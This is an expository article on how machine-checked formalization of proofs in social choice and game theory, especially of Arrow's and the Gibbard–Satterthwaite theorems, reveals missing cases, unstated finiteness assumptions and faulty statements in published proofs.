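# Hidden assumptions and errors found by formalizing proofs in economics and decision theory

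## How formalizing a proof exposes what it leaves out

Economists and decision theorists publish many of their results as theorems. A theorem about voting, auctions or rational choice states conditions, such as that every voter ranks all the candidates, and a conclusion that follows from them. The author writes the proof in ordinary prose mixed with symbols, for readers who know the field, and leaves out steps that those readers can supply. Referees check the proof by reading it.

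Since the early 2000s, a few researchers have checked proofs in economics and decision theory by rewriting them for a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Lean, Coq (now Rocq) or Mizar that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. The result, with all its definitions, theorems and proofs, is called a formalization. Writing one is slow. Wiedijk (2009), in *Formalizing Arrow's theorem*, gives a rule of thumb of one week of full-time work per textbook page. Part of that time is spent filling in steps left out of the printed proof. Most of these steps are routine, but occasionally one requires a case that the author did not consider or a condition missing from the theorem.

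### What a proof assistant does

The user of a proof assistant first defines terms like "preference" or "auction", then states the theorem, and then writes a proof script. In Lean the script is usually a list of commands called tactics. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains that stating a theorem creates a goal, which the user must prove, and a list of facts available for proving it. A tactic either proves the goal or replaces it with other goals that would be enough to establish it. If the script ends with any goals unproved, Lean reports an error and lists them. Rocq also works backward from the conclusion to the assumptions.

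Tactics can be large, complicated programs, and they contain bugs. Users don't have to trust them, because each tactic builds a piece of a complete, detailed proof, and a small separate program, the kernel, checks the whole proof. According to Lean's reference manual, a faulty tactic can at worst produce a confusing error message. The proof's reliability therefore depends on the kernel, which designers keep short enough for people to inspect. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, was 394 lines long when Wiedijk wrote. Kernels can have bugs too, but in practice these are a minor worry.

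### A worked example

Most people would readily accept that every preference ranking has a top alternative, and a proof fits in one sentence: start with any alternative, move to a better one if there is one, and stop when there is none.

To formalize this, the user first needs a definition of a preference. Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EconCSLib*, a Lean library for computational economics, provide a suitable one. A preference on a set A is a relation R with the properties below, where "a R b" means that a is at least as good as b:

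- reflexive: a R a, for every a in A
- transitive: if a R b and b R c, then a R c
- total: for all a and b in A, a R b or b R a (or both, if they tie)

(Reflexivity follows from totality by taking b to be a, so including it is redundant but harmless.) The statement is then that for every set A and every preference R on A, there is a t in A such that t R b for every b in A.

The instruction "stop when there is none" depends on the lemma that every finite, non-empty set of alternatives A has a top. The user has to find this lemma in a library or prove it by induction on the number of alternatives. If A has one alternative, that alternative is a top by reflexivity. If A has more, removing one of them, x, leaves a smaller set, which has a top, t, by the induction hypothesis. By totality, t R x or x R t. If t R x, then t is a top of A. If x R t, then x R b for any other alternative b by transitivity,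 since t R b, so x is a top of A.

The user now applies the lemma to the original claim. Lean compares the lemma's conclusion with the goal and they match. The lemma also has conditions, however, and Lean opens a new goal for each one that the user has not supplied. The script stops with two goals open:

1. A is non-empty.
2. A is finite.

The available facts are that A is a set and that R is a reflexive, transitive and total relation on it. None of these facts restricts the number of alternatives, and without such a restriction the claim is false as printed, so no script can prove it. For example, let A be the integers and let a R b mean a ≥ b, so that larger numbers are better. This relation is reflexive, transitive and total, but there is no top alternative because for every integer the next one up is better. The claim also fails when A is empty, since R then has all three properties trivially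 but there is no alternative to be the top. The theorem needs two more conditions, that A is finite and that it is nonempty. With these added, the script goes through.

Other repairs are possible. The negative integers, again with larger numbers better, are an infinite set with a top, −1. This particular proof needs finiteness, but a weaker condition might be enough. The proof assistant does not help choose between them.

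An open goal shows only that something is missing from the proof. If A were the list of candidates on a ballot paper, the user could close both goals in a line or two, and the omission would not matter. The integers are a counterexample, so the problem here is in the theorem itself.

Whether the goals appear depends on how the user wrote the definitions. Bei and colleagues deliberately leave finiteness out of their basic definitions and add it only to the theorems that need it. Wiedijk instead declares in his Mizar text, just before the theorem, that the voters and the alternatives form finite, non-empty sets. After such a declaration, the top-alternative proof would run without stopping, and only a reader who compared the declaration with the printed theorem would notice the extra conditions. Mizar also has a tool that flags references to assumptions a step does not need. Wiedijk used it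 to find exactly where his proof depends on having at least three alternatives.

### Kinds of defect

Some defects in a published theorem or its proof are much more serious than others. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern the top of a ranking.

| Defect | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | A true step that the text does not prove | The induction sets one alternative aside and takes the top of the rest, and the author forgets the set with only one alternative, where there is no rest. |
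| Misprint | A slip of notation | The proof ends with "b R t" where it needs "t R b". |
| Unstated assumption | A condition that the proof needs and the theorem does not mention | "Every ranking has a top alternative", with a proof that works only for finite sets. |
| Wrong proof of a true result | The argument fails, but another one establishes the same theorem | "Every finite, non-empty ranking has a top, because any two alternatives are comparable." |
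| False as stated | A counterexample meets all the printed conditions | "Every finite, non-empty ranking has exactly one top alternative." |

The example of a gap is also a missing case, because the written argument omits a situation that the theorem covers. The wrong proof fails because comparability does not guarantee a best alternative. In rock, paper, scissors, any two moves are comparable, but every move loses to another. The last claim fails when two alternatives tie for first place.

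A gap or misprint in a proof leaves the theorem unchanged, so a reader may go on using it. A misprint in the theorem's statement is worse, because people copy statements. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, describes a Lean library that he uses to formalize whole research papers. It is separate from Bei and colleagues' library of the same name. In one of the formalized papers, a paper on recommender systems that he co-authored, a printed bound appears to lack a factor of 2. The corrected bound still supports the paper's long-run result, but anyone who used the printed bound in a calculation would have got a wrong number.

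When a proof is wrong but its result is true, readers still have no good reason to believe the result until someone finds a sound proof. Anyone who used the same method on a related problem may have reached a result that is false.

Unstated assumptions limit where a theorem applies. A theorem that turns out to require a finite set of options still covers ballots, but not a choice among all possible tax rates. Garg gives a real example from a paper on rating systems, where the claim that a certain variance strictly decreases holds only if each product's quality, which is a probability, lies strictly between 0 and 1.

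An unstated assumption often makes a theorem false as stated, as in the ranking example, but sometimes only the proof depends on it. Suppose an author proves the top-alternative theorem for finite, non-empty sets by an argument that assumes no two alternatives tie. The theorem holds even with ties, so a better proof can drop the assumption. If a theorem is false as stated, readers cannot rely on it until someone repairs it. The repair can be slight, such as replacing "exactly one top" with "at least one top", or it can exclude the cases that made the theorem useful.

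### What the machine checks and what a person must check

A definition, a statement or a proof can be wrong, and Lean's kernel guarantees only that the proof is valid. Lean also rejects statements that make no grammatical sense, such as a comparison between a voter and a number, but it cannot check whether a formal statement matches the theorem the economist had in mind. Lean's reference manual therefore separates the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from "what does the theorem statement mean". Even the manual's strictest procedure, which uses independent checkers and a sealed-off environment for building the proof, relies on a person to get the statement right.

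Errors in a definition can be hard to see. Suppose a user wants to rule out ties and writes that for all a and b, exactly one of a R b and b R a holds, but forgets to require that a and b be different. The condition fails whenever a and b are the same alternative, because a R b and b R a are then the same statement. No relation on a non-empty set then counts as a preference, so the kernel would accept a proof that every preference on such a set has a top, and also a proof that none does. A definition of "prime number" in Isabelle once had a similar error, and no number satisfied it.

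Errors in formalizing a theorem's statement are harder to notice than gaps in its proof, because the English can have several readings. A "top alternative" may be at least as good as every other alternative, or strictly better than all of them. For a finite, non-empty set, the theorem is true on the first reading and false on the second, so a formalizer who chooses carelessly might prove something the paper did not claim. Wiedijk writes that he was surprised by how long it took him to settle on the right formal version of the theorem he was working on.

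People have to compare the formal statement with the printed one, a step called here the translation check. Wiedijk suggests keeping the statement simple and the chain of definitions behind it fairly short. Another safeguard is to prove familiar facts about the new definitions, since those facts will usually fail to hold if a definition is faulty. A third is to see whether the paper's own argument carries over step by step, since it probably would not if the formal notions differed from the paper's. Garg has the definitions and theorem statements of each paper collected in one compact file, so that a person can read it and ignore the proofs, which may run to more than a hundred thousand lines. The reader still has to look up what the library means by a word like "convex". Garg reports that errors in formalization are most common at this translation step.

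### Interactive proof and exhaustive search

In interactive proof, a person supplies an argument and the machine checks it. Exhaustive search needs no such argument. A SAT solver takes a finite list of yes-or-no variables with conditions on them, and either finds values that meet every condition or proves that none exist. SMT solvers extend this to conditions on numbers and other data. For rankings of three alternatives, nine variables are enough, one for each ordered pair, and a solver could confirm that every ranking of the three has a top. Tang and Lin applied the method in 2009 to the smallest case of Arrow's theorem, a result on the impossibility of fair voting rules. *An economist's guide to mechanized reasoning* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2012) gives the size of the encoding as 35,973 variables and 106,354 clauses, which the solver handled in under a second. An induction by hand then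 extended the result to larger cases. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2018) reports that search can also find new theorems, as when Geist and Endriss used it to obtain 84 impossibility theorems in 2011. But the user has to fix the number of voters and alternatives before the search begins, so the search cannot reveal an unstated finiteness assumption. It also does not check the published proof.

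### A short history

Voting theory came first. Tobias Nipkow formalized Arrow's theorem in Isabelle in 2002 and later added the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns voters who misreport their preferences. Peter Gammie completed Isabelle proofs of both between December 2006 and April 2007. Wiedijk submitted a Mizar version of Arrow's theorem in August 2007 and learned of Nipkow's earlier work the following year. Nipkow and Wiedijk both published accounts in 2009, and Nipkow was cautious about whether such work would lead to new insights into social choice or theorem proving. In May 2012 two computer scientists and an economist began the ForMaRE project at the University of Birmingham. In *The ForMaRE Project*, Lange, Rowat and Kerber (2013) observed that computer scientists had done almost all the formalizing in economics. They wanted economists to take it up, and started with Vickrey's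 theorem on second-price auctions, which they worked on in four systems. By 2026 language models could write much of the formal text, which the proof assistant then checked. In June of that year Bei and colleagues had a library of more than 1,300 theorems and lemmas. On 2 July Garg's library held 20 fully formalized papers, 14 of them his own, and 4 partially formalized ones. Garg had written none of the Lean himself. One paper took about a week's quota on a $200-a-month subscription.

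## Missing cases in the proofs of Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose three voters rank three candidates in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a majority vote on each pair gives a cycle instead of a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings, not only majority voting, violates at least one of a few modest-looking conditions.

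Arrow's theorem has many proofs, some only a page long. Formalizers have worked through three of them, and most of the errors they found were missing cases.

### The two theorems

Arrow's theorem concerns a fixed set of alternatives and a fixed, finite group of voters. Each voter ranks all the alternatives, possibly with ties. A profile is a list of rankings, one for each voter, and a social welfare function is a rule that turns a profile into a comparison of the alternatives for society as a whole. Arrow restated his conditions on such rules in the second edition of his book, in 1963. They have since settled into a standard form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out:

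- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity (also called weak Pareto): if every voter ranks a strictly above b, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every voter orders a and b the same way in two profiles, then society orders a and b the same way in both. There are three ways to order them: a above b, b above a, or a tie.
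- Non-dictatorship: no voter is a dictator. A dictator is a voter such that, in every profile and for every a and b, if that voter ranks a strictly above b, so does society.

The theorem is that with three or more alternatives, no social welfare function meets all five conditions. The proofs below assume the first four and show that some voter is a dictator.

Small changes to this wording make the theorem false. Wiedijk at first read unanimity as the condition that if every voter ranks a at least as high as b, then society does too. A rule that always ranks all the alternatives as tied meets that condition and independence, and has no dictator. The theorem also fails if a dictator is defined as a voter whose ranking society always copies exactly, ties included. For example, a rule for two voters, Ann and Bob, could follow Ann's ranking and use Bob's only to break Ann's ties. This rule meets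 the first four conditions, but society does not always copy either voter's ranking exactly. Ann is a dictator only in the sense defined above. Wiedijk also missed this point at first. He later noted that in the proof he had formalized, the dictator can make society rank one alternative above another but cannot make it rank two as tied.

A slip in the independence condition is harder to see because the theorem stays true. Nipkow's *Social Choice Theory in HOL* prints a formal version that depends only on whether each voter ranks a strictly below b. Two profiles then count as alike even if a voter ties a with b in one and ranks a above b in the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this one-way condition is a mistake if it is meant to express Arrow's. Under Ann and Bob's rule, when Bob ranks a below b, society ranks a below b if Ann ties them, but a above b if Ann ranks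 a above b. Arrow's condition permits this because Ann's ranking of a and b has changed, while the one-way condition forbids it because she does not rank a strictly below b in either case.

As printed, Nipkow's theorem for rankings with ties assumes slightly more than Arrow's, so it leaves out some rules that Arrow's covers. The repair is easy, since Wiedijk's Mizar version of the same proof uses the full condition. The one-way form is a more restrictive assumption, so it would have made the theorem weaker, not stronger as Wiedijk wrote. For rankings without ties, the two conditions are equivalent.

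The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, concerns rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings, where the rankings have no ties. A voter can manipulate a rule if, in some profile, submitting a false ranking produces a winner the voter truly prefers to the one an honest ranking would produce. A rule that no voter can manipulate is strategyproof. According to the theorem, if there are at least three alternatives and each wins in some profile, then a strategyproof rule has a dictator, meaning a voter whose top-ranked alternative always wins. The theorem needs the condition that each alternative can win, because a majority vote between two fixed candidates that ignores everyone else on the ballot is strategyproof and has no dictator.

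### A tie in Geanakoplos's first proof

John Geanakoplos gave three short proofs of Arrow's theorem in a 2001 technical report and published a revised version in *Economic Theory* in 2005. Nipkow and Wiedijk both formalized the report's first proof, called here the extremal proof, which has four steps.

1. If every voter puts b at the very top or the very bottom, society does too. Suppose it did not. Then there would be distinct alternatives a and c, both different from b, with a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c in the social ranking. Let every voter move c to just above a. Since b is at one end of every ballot, nobody has to move anything past b. By independence, society still ranks a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, and so a at least as high as c. But every voter now ranks c above a, so by unanimity society ranks c above a. This is a contradiction.
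2. Some voter can move b from the bottom of the social ranking to the top. Start with every voter putting b last, so that society does too, by unanimity. Let the voters move b from last place to first, one after another. When they have all done so, society puts b first. By step 1, b is never in the middle along the way, so it jumps from bottom to top when one particular voter moves it. That person is the pivotal voter for b.
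3. The pivotal voter for b dictates every pair that does not include b. Suppose this voter ranks a above c. Put b between a and c on this voter's ballot, and on every other ballot put b at whichever end it occupied at the moment of the jump. The voters now compare a with b exactly as they did just before the jump, when society had b at the bottom, so society ranks a above b. They compare b with c exactly as they did just after the jump, when society had b at the top, so society ranks b above c. It follows that society ranks a above c. By independence it did so before anyone moved b.
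4. The pivotal voter for b also dictates pairs that include b. Take such a pair, a and b, and some third alternative c. By step 3, the pivotal voter for c dictates a against b. But in step 2 the pivotal voter for b reversed society's order of a and b while everyone else's ballot stayed the same. The two pivotal voters must therefore be the same person.

Both formalizers got stuck on the word "distinct" in step 1. If b is not strictly above everything else, then some other alternative a is at least as high as b. If b is not strictly below everything else, then some other alternative c is no higher than b. At this point, a and c could still be the same alternative, tied with b. Suppose, for example, that society ranks d first and ties a and b for last. Then a meets both conditions and could be picked both times. The next step moves c above a, which makes no sense if they are the same alternative.

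The step can be repaired with any alternative d other than a and b. If d is at least as high as b, d serves as the upper alternative and a as the lower one. Otherwise b is above d, so a serves as the upper alternative and d as the lower one. This repair took Nipkow about 20 lines of Isabelle and Wiedijk 25 lines of Mizar. It also relies on the theorem's assumption of three alternatives. By running Mizar's tool for spotting unused assumptions, Wiedijk found two other places that rely on it. Step 4 chooses a third alternative, while step 2 needs only two, because if b were the only alternative, it would be at the top and the bottom at once and could not jump. He thought a more careful choice of the pivotal voter would probably remove the assumption from step 2.

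Nipkow found no errors in Geanakoplos's proof, only two statements that needed more detail: the one involving the tie and the claim in step 4 that the two voters are the same. He describes the second as fairly straightforward and says the text hints at it. Wiedijk also reports no "real errors", only omissions of trivial cases, though he allows that someone might call the proof incomplete because of the tie. He had studied the proof before he began formalizing it, but was still surprised to find that he could not skip this case in Mizar.

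Most of the extra length of a formalization comes from something other than missing cases. Geanakoplos's proof takes up about a page and a half, including definitions. Nipkow's version takes about six pages, or 350 lines, and relies on a further 100 lines of preliminary lemmas. Wiedijk formalized the same proof in three days, after a two-day false start. His file has 1,121 lines, about 150 of which derive a variant of the theorem that he added later. Much of this material spells out what a human reader sees at a glance, such as that a voter can move c above a without disturbing b.

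### Overlapping pairs in the third proof

Nipkow had meant to formalize the last of Geanakoplos's three proofs, called the neutrality proof here, because it looked the shortest. He could not formalize it in Isabelle in 2002 and turned to the extremal proof instead. He returned to the neutrality proof after the revised version appeared in 2005. This time he used rankings without ties and dropped the assumption that the number of alternatives is finite, which the proof turned out not to need.

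The main lemma, pairwise neutrality, is that society treats every pair of alternatives alike. More exactly, take two profiles, P and P′, and two pairs, (a, b) and (a′, b′), where a differs from b and a′ differs from b′. If every voter orders a and b in P the same way as a′ and b′ in P′, then society does too.

For most pairs the proof is short. Suppose society ranks a above b in P. On every ballot in P, move a′ to just above a and b′ to just below b. (If a′ is a or b′ is b, leave it where it is.) The voters still order a and b as they did, so by independence society still ranks a above b. By unanimity society ranks a′ above a and b above b′, so it ranks a′ above b′. Every voter now orders a′ and b′ as in P′, so by independence society ranks a′ above b′ in P′ as well. The same argument with the pairs exchanged gives the converse.

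The argument fails if a′ is b or b′ is a. If a′ is b, moving a′ to just above a puts b above a on every ballot, but the argument has to preserve the original order of a and b. The table lists the possible pairs, where c and d stand for alternatives other than a and b.

| (a′, b′) | Covered in 2001? | Covered in 2005? | Nipkow's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, c), (c, b) or (c, d) | Yes | Yes | Move a′ next to a and b′ next to b |
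| (b, a) | No | Yes | Go through a third alternative |
| (b, c) or (c, a) | No | No | Reverse every ballot, then combine the two arguments above |

For the pair (b, a), Nipkow replaces one member at a time, going from (a, b) to (a, c), then to (b, c), then to (b, a). The short argument works for each replacement. For (b, c), he reverses every ballot so that a and b change places, then replaces a with c. It is quicker to go from (a, b) to (a, c) and then to (b, c), using the short argument twice. The missing cases are therefore easy to prove once someone has noticed them.

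In July 2002 Nipkow emailed Geanakoplos about two problems in the report. The text did not make clear that the lemma involves two different profiles, and the proof did not cover the cases a = b′ or b = a′. The 2005 article mentions both profiles explicitly and adds a case, but its condition is a = b′ *and* b = a′ when it should be *or*. The article's other case lists three forms that (a′, b′) can take. After "a lot of head-scratching" and with Isabelle's help, Nipkow worked out that this list is a complicated way of saying that a ≠ b′ and b ≠ a′. Neither case covers (a′, b′) = (b, c) or (c, a).

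The rest of the proof depends on the pairs that the article omits. In the version that Nipkow formalized, every voter starts with b above a, and the voters switch to a above b one at a time. Society switches when some voter n does. To show that n dictates some alternative c over another, d, the proof introduces a third alternative e and uses neutrality to compare the pair (c, e) with the original pair (a, b). If c is b and d is a, the proof must compare (b, e) with (a, b), which is one of the missing cases. Without that case, the proof does not show that n is a dictator over every pair.

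Noam Nisan's 2007 chapter in the textbook *Algorithmic Game Theory* follows the 2005 proof. To handle the overlaps, Nisan remarked that one can assume a′ ≠ b by renaming. Nipkow could not see how this covered the pair (b, a), and asked him. Nisan replied that the lemma's assumption rules that pair out, but he wrote the assumption with the same profile on both sides. He would be right if there were only one profile, since no voter can rank a below b exactly when he ranks b below a. But the lemma has two profiles, and every voter may order a and b one way in P and the other way in P′. Nipkow had found this same point unclear in the 2001 report. He adds that the rest of Nisan's proof fails whenever b′ = a.

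The lemma and Arrow's theorem are both true, so in the terms used earlier these are gaps. But the author had received an email about the gap before revising the paper for a journal, and it still appears in the journal version and in a later textbook chapter.

### From Arrow's theorem to Gibbard–Satterthwaite

Nisan's chapter also derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's, and Nipkow's formalization roughly follows that derivation. The proof uses a rule that picks winners to build a rule that ranks candidates. The new rule ranks a above b if the original rule elects a when both are moved to the top of every ballot without changing their relative order. The proof then shows that the new rule meets Arrow's conditions, and therefore has a dictator, and that the same voter is a dictator for the original rule.

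Nipkow does this with the help of two lemmas, both of which assume that the rule is strategyproof:

- Monotonicity: if the ballots change, but every alternative that a voter ranked below the winner stays below it on that voter's ballot, then the winner stays the same.
- Top-unanimity: if every voter puts the members of some set S above all the other alternatives, then the winner is a member of S. (This lemma also uses the assumption that each alternative can win.)

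He proves both claims by changing the ballots one voter at a time. If one of these changes made either claim false, that voter would gain by misreporting their ranking in one of the two profiles, so the rule would not be strategyproof.

Nisan writes only "obvious" for the last part of the derivation, that the dictator of the ranking is also the dictator of the original rule. Nipkow disagrees and gives an argument. Let w be the winner in some profile and let a be any other alternative. Suppose every voter moves a and w to the top of their ballot. No voter has moved anything from below w to above it, so by monotonicity w still wins, and the constructed ranking therefore puts w above a. The dictator must then also rank w above a. Since a was arbitrary, w is at the top of the dictator's ballot.

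This is short because monotonicity is already available as a lemma. Nisan has no such lemma and instead proves each instance he needs with a small induction over the voters. He would have needed another induction here. Nipkow could not see how to avoid it, and he found the omission puzzling because Nisan had spelled out all the others.

Nipkow also gives two examples of smaller omissions. Nisan's version of top-unanimity does not exclude the empty set, for which it is false because no winner can belong to the empty set. His definition of the constructed ranking also does not require a and b to be different. If every voter puts a at the top, the rule elects a, so under this definition a ranks strictly above itself. Adding a few symbols fixes each omission, and neither affects the theorem. They are still worse than a skipped step in that they make the printed lemma and definition wrong.

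Nipkow's formalization gives some reason to doubt that the two theorems are easy to derive from each other, though authors often treat them as equivalent in this sense. His derivation of Gibbard–Satterthwaite from Arrow's theorem is only 20% shorter than his direct proofs of Arrow's theorem. Much of the work is in checking that the constructed ranking is a ranking and meets the other conditions.

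### Sen's older proof

Peter Gammie's Isabelle proofs, which he wrote independently of Nipkow, follow Amartya Sen's 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. Sen's proof of Arrow's theorem uses semi-decisive groups of voters. A group is semi-decisive for x over y if society ranks x above y whenever all the members do and everyone else ranks y above x. By unanimity, the group of all voters is semi-decisive, so there must be a smallest semi-decisive group. If it had more than one member, Sen could split it and use a profile like the one in Condorcet's paradox to find a smaller semi-decisive group, so it has exactly one member. The other half of the proof shows that a voter who is semi-decisive for one pair is a dictator.

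Gammie (2026) describes *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem* as a fairly literal encoding of Sen's proofs. He calls the proofs lucid and reports no errors in them. His complaints are about the labour, and he comments "This is just tedious" on one of the profiles he had to construct. The main complication in the half of the proof about dictators was Sen's use of independence. On paper, one can say how the voters order three alternatives and add that the others do not matter. In Isabelle, Gammie had to construct a complete profile, decide where every other alternative goes on every ballot, and prove that each ballot is a ranking.

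Overlapping pairs also come up in Gammie's formalization of Sen's liberal paradox, another result from the book. Sen proved that no rule can give each of two people the final say over some pair of alternatives, respect unanimity, and always leave society with at least one best alternative. The two people's pairs may be identical, share one alternative, or have nothing in common. Gammie's proof distinguishes seven ways in which the pairs can be related, and needs three types of profile to deal with them. By contrast, he was pleased to find that the proof of May's theorem, a characterization of majority voting, covers situations with too few voters or alternatives for any conflict without treating them separately.

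### Routley's charge

In 1979, long before anyone formalized a proof of Arrow's theorem, the logician Richard Routley wrote that the standard and textbook proofs were, like the original ones, "invalid". Few people took notice. Nipkow, who quotes the charge, found three citations of Routley's paper on Google Scholar and more than 5,000 of the Arrow book it criticizes. Wiedijk suggests that one might regard Routley's own proof as the first fully correct one.

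Proof assistants have now accepted three different proofs of Arrow's theorem, so the theorem itself is not in doubt. This does not refute Routley's *Repairing proofs of Arrow's general impossibility theorem and enlarging the scope of the theorem*, which criticized the proofs but did not claim that the theorem was false.

Whether the complaint is fair depends partly on what "invalid" means. To a logician, an argument is invalid if its conclusion does not follow from what comes before it. By this standard, the proofs of pairwise neutrality from 2001, 2005 and 2007 are invalid because they do not establish the lemma for every pair it covers. A strict logician might say the same of the extremal proof, because of the tie between a and b. Most mathematicians would call a proof invalid only if they could not repair it without a new idea. None of these defects is that serious, so "incomplete" would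 be a fairer description of the proofs.

Routley's claim also covered the standard proofs in general, and the formalizations support that part less. Of the proofs formalized here, only Sen's was in print by 1979, since Geanakoplos and Nisan wrote decades later. Gammie seems to have formalized Sen's proof in Isabelle without correcting it. This counts against a charge that covers all the standard proofs, and it means that Sen's proof, rather than Routley's, may have been the first correct one. The evidence is not conclusive, because Gammie did not set out to compare his version with Sen's line by line, as Nipkow did with Geanakoplos's, and he may have filled small gaps without mentioning them. None of the three formalizers worked from Arrow's original proof, so their results neither confirm nor refute what Routley wrote about it.

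## Finiteness assumptions in voting and game theory

Nipkow and Wiedijk both started from a version of Arrow's theorem with finitely many voters and finitely many alternatives. The theorem needs only the first of these assumptions, although the two look alike and authors often state them together. With infinitely many voters, the theorem is false.

### Finitely many alternatives

In his first formalization, Nipkow represented each ballot by a utility function, which gives each alternative a real number, higher for better alternatives. To move b to the top of a ballot, he took the highest number on it, added 1, and gave the result to b. With infinitely many alternatives there may be no highest number, so he assumed that the set of alternatives was finite.

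The assumption comes from this way of representing ballots, and Arrow's theorem holds without it. A ballot can also be a set of pairs (x, y), each meaning that y is above x. To move b to the top, one deletes every pair that contains b and adds (x, b) for every other alternative x, which works even if there are infinitely many alternatives. Nipkow used pairs in his second formalization and could drop the assumption, which Routley had also found unnecessary. Geanakoplos's extremal proof would also work with pairs, because it only moves an alternative to the top, to the bottom, or next to another one.

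Without the finiteness assumption, Nipkow had to prove that the two ballots his second proof starts from exist. Neither has ties, and one ranks a above b while the other ranks b above a. For an infinite set of alternatives, it is not obvious that any ranking without ties exists. Nipkow used the well-ordering theorem, a powerful result of set theory, to show that one does, and remarked that this "may be overkill". The theorem is unnecessary because the proof can split into two cases. If the set has no ranking without ties, there are no profiles, and every voter is trivially a dictator. If it has one, moving a to just above or just below b gives the two ballots.

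An unneeded assumption leaves a theorem true but keeps people from applying it to some cases where its conclusion holds. Proof assistants do not always reveal such assumptions. Mizar's tool for finding unused assumptions checks only labelled references, so it could not flag Wiedijk's declaration of finiteness, which has no label.

### Preferences that leave some outcomes uncompared

Game theory has a similar unneeded assumption, though it is about how players compare outcomes, not about finiteness. In a sequential game, such as chess, players move in turn. A strategy profile specifies what each player would do at every point where they might have to move. It is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own choices, and a subgame perfect equilibrium if this also holds from every later point in the game. In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that every finite sequential game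 has a Nash equilibrium. He used backward induction, which settles the last choices first and then works back to the start.

Payoffs in such games are usually real numbers, so a player can compare any two outcomes. Le Roux (2007), in *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, allowed players to have any preferences. For example, a player might care first about their own payoff and, if that is equal, prefer an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody. If two outcomes give this player the same payoff but each is better for a different person, the player prefers neither.

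Le Roux proved in Coq that the following are equivalent:

1. No player's preferences contain a cycle.
2. Every finite sequential game with these players and outcomes has a Nash equilibrium.
3. Every such game has a subgame perfect equilibrium.

Plain backward induction is not enough to prove this. Suppose a single player prefers y to z and has no other preferences. She first chooses between z and moving on, and if she moves on, she chooses between x and y. She has no preference between x and y, so backward induction may pick x at the later choice. She has no preference between x and z either, so it may then pick z at the earlier one. But she could have moved on and chosen y, which she prefers to z, so this is not an equilibrium.

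The repair is to first extend each player's preferences to a complete ranking, which is always possible if the preferences contain no cycle. Backward induction then finds a subgame perfect equilibrium for the complete rankings. This is also a subgame perfect equilibrium for the original preferences, since they contain fewer comparisons and so give players fewer reasons to change their choices. Conversely, if a player's preferences contain a cycle, a game in which that player chooses once among the outcomes in the cycle has no equilibrium, because the player prefers another outcome to whichever one they pick.

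Le Roux also assumes that some procedure can decide whether a player prefers one outcome to another, because his proof computes the equilibrium. The games must be finite too. If a player can name any whole number and receive that many dollars, the player's preferences contain no cycle, but there is no best choice and therefore no equilibrium.

### Infinitely many voters

Economists sometimes use an infinite set of voters to model a very large population or a society that includes all future generations. Arrow's theorem fails for such a set. Peter Fishburn published a counterexample in 1970, and Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann analysed such counterexamples in 1972.

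The counterexample depends on a way of deciding which groups of voters win. An ultrafilter is a collection U of groups, called winning groups here, with these properties:

- The group of all voters wins, and the empty group does not.
- If a group wins, so does every group that contains it.
- If two groups win, the voters who belong to both also form a winning group.
- For every group, exactly one of two things is true: the group wins, or everyone outside it does.

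One way to get an ultrafilter is to pick a voter and let a group win if it includes that voter. Such an ultrafilter is called principal and amounts to a dictatorship. In a non-principal ultrafilter, no voter wins alone.

With finitely many voters, every ultrafilter is principal. Suppose no voter won alone. Then for each voter, the group of everyone else would win. By repeated use of the third property, the voters common to all these groups would also form a winning group. But no voter is in all of them, and the empty group cannot win. This argument fails for infinitely many voters, because the third property can be applied only finitely many times. The axiom of choice implies that every infinite set has a non-principal ultrafilter, but does not give an explicit example.

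Now take a non-principal ultrafilter on an infinite set of voters. Let society rank a at least as high as b exactly when the voters who do so form a winning group. By the fourth property, society then ranks a strictly above b exactly when the voters who rank a strictly above b win. This rule accepts every profile, and it meets Arrow's other conditions too:

- Totality: if the voters who rank a at least as high as b do not win, then everyone else does. Those voters all rank b above a, so society ranks b above a.
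- Transitivity: suppose society ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c. Two groups of voters agree with these comparisons, and both win, so the voters who belong to both groups also win. All of them rank a at least as high as c, and so society does too.
- Unanimity: if every voter ranks a above b, so does society, because the group of all voters wins.
- Independence: the social order of a and b depends only on how each voter orders a and b.
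- Non-dictatorship: take any voter, and suppose this voter ranks a above b while everyone else ranks b above a. The others form a winning group, so society ranks b above a.

The third property, that any two winning groups overlap in a winning group, prevents cycles. In Condorcet's example, any two majorities share a voter, but the shared voters may be a minority. If the voters form three blocks, each with a different one of Condorcet's three orders, exactly one block wins, and society adopts its order.

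The proofs in the previous section fail in different places. The extremal proof fails because there is no pivotal voter. Suppose voters 1, 2, 3 and so on move b from last place to first in turn. After any number of moves, only finitely many voters have put b first, and a finite group never wins, so society still puts b last. Society puts b first when all the voters do, but no single voter brings about the change. Nipkow's version of this step is an induction on the number of voters who still have b in last place, so that number has to be finite. Sen's proof fails because it begins with a smallest semi-decisive group. Under this rule there isn't one, since any winning group can be split in two and one of the parts will win.

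The rule is hardly democratic. No matter how the voters are divided into a thousand groups, one group gets its way whenever its members agree. Kirman and Sondermann wrote of "invisible dictators".

### Remarks outside the formalization

Wiedijk writes, in both the preprint and the journal version, that one can drop the finiteness condition on the voters, the alternatives, or both without affecting the theorem, although the proof he presents would no longer work. This is true for the alternatives but not for the voters. Nipkow is more careful, saying only that generalizations to infinitely many voters exist and take more work. Any such generalization has to change the theorem's conclusion or add a condition.

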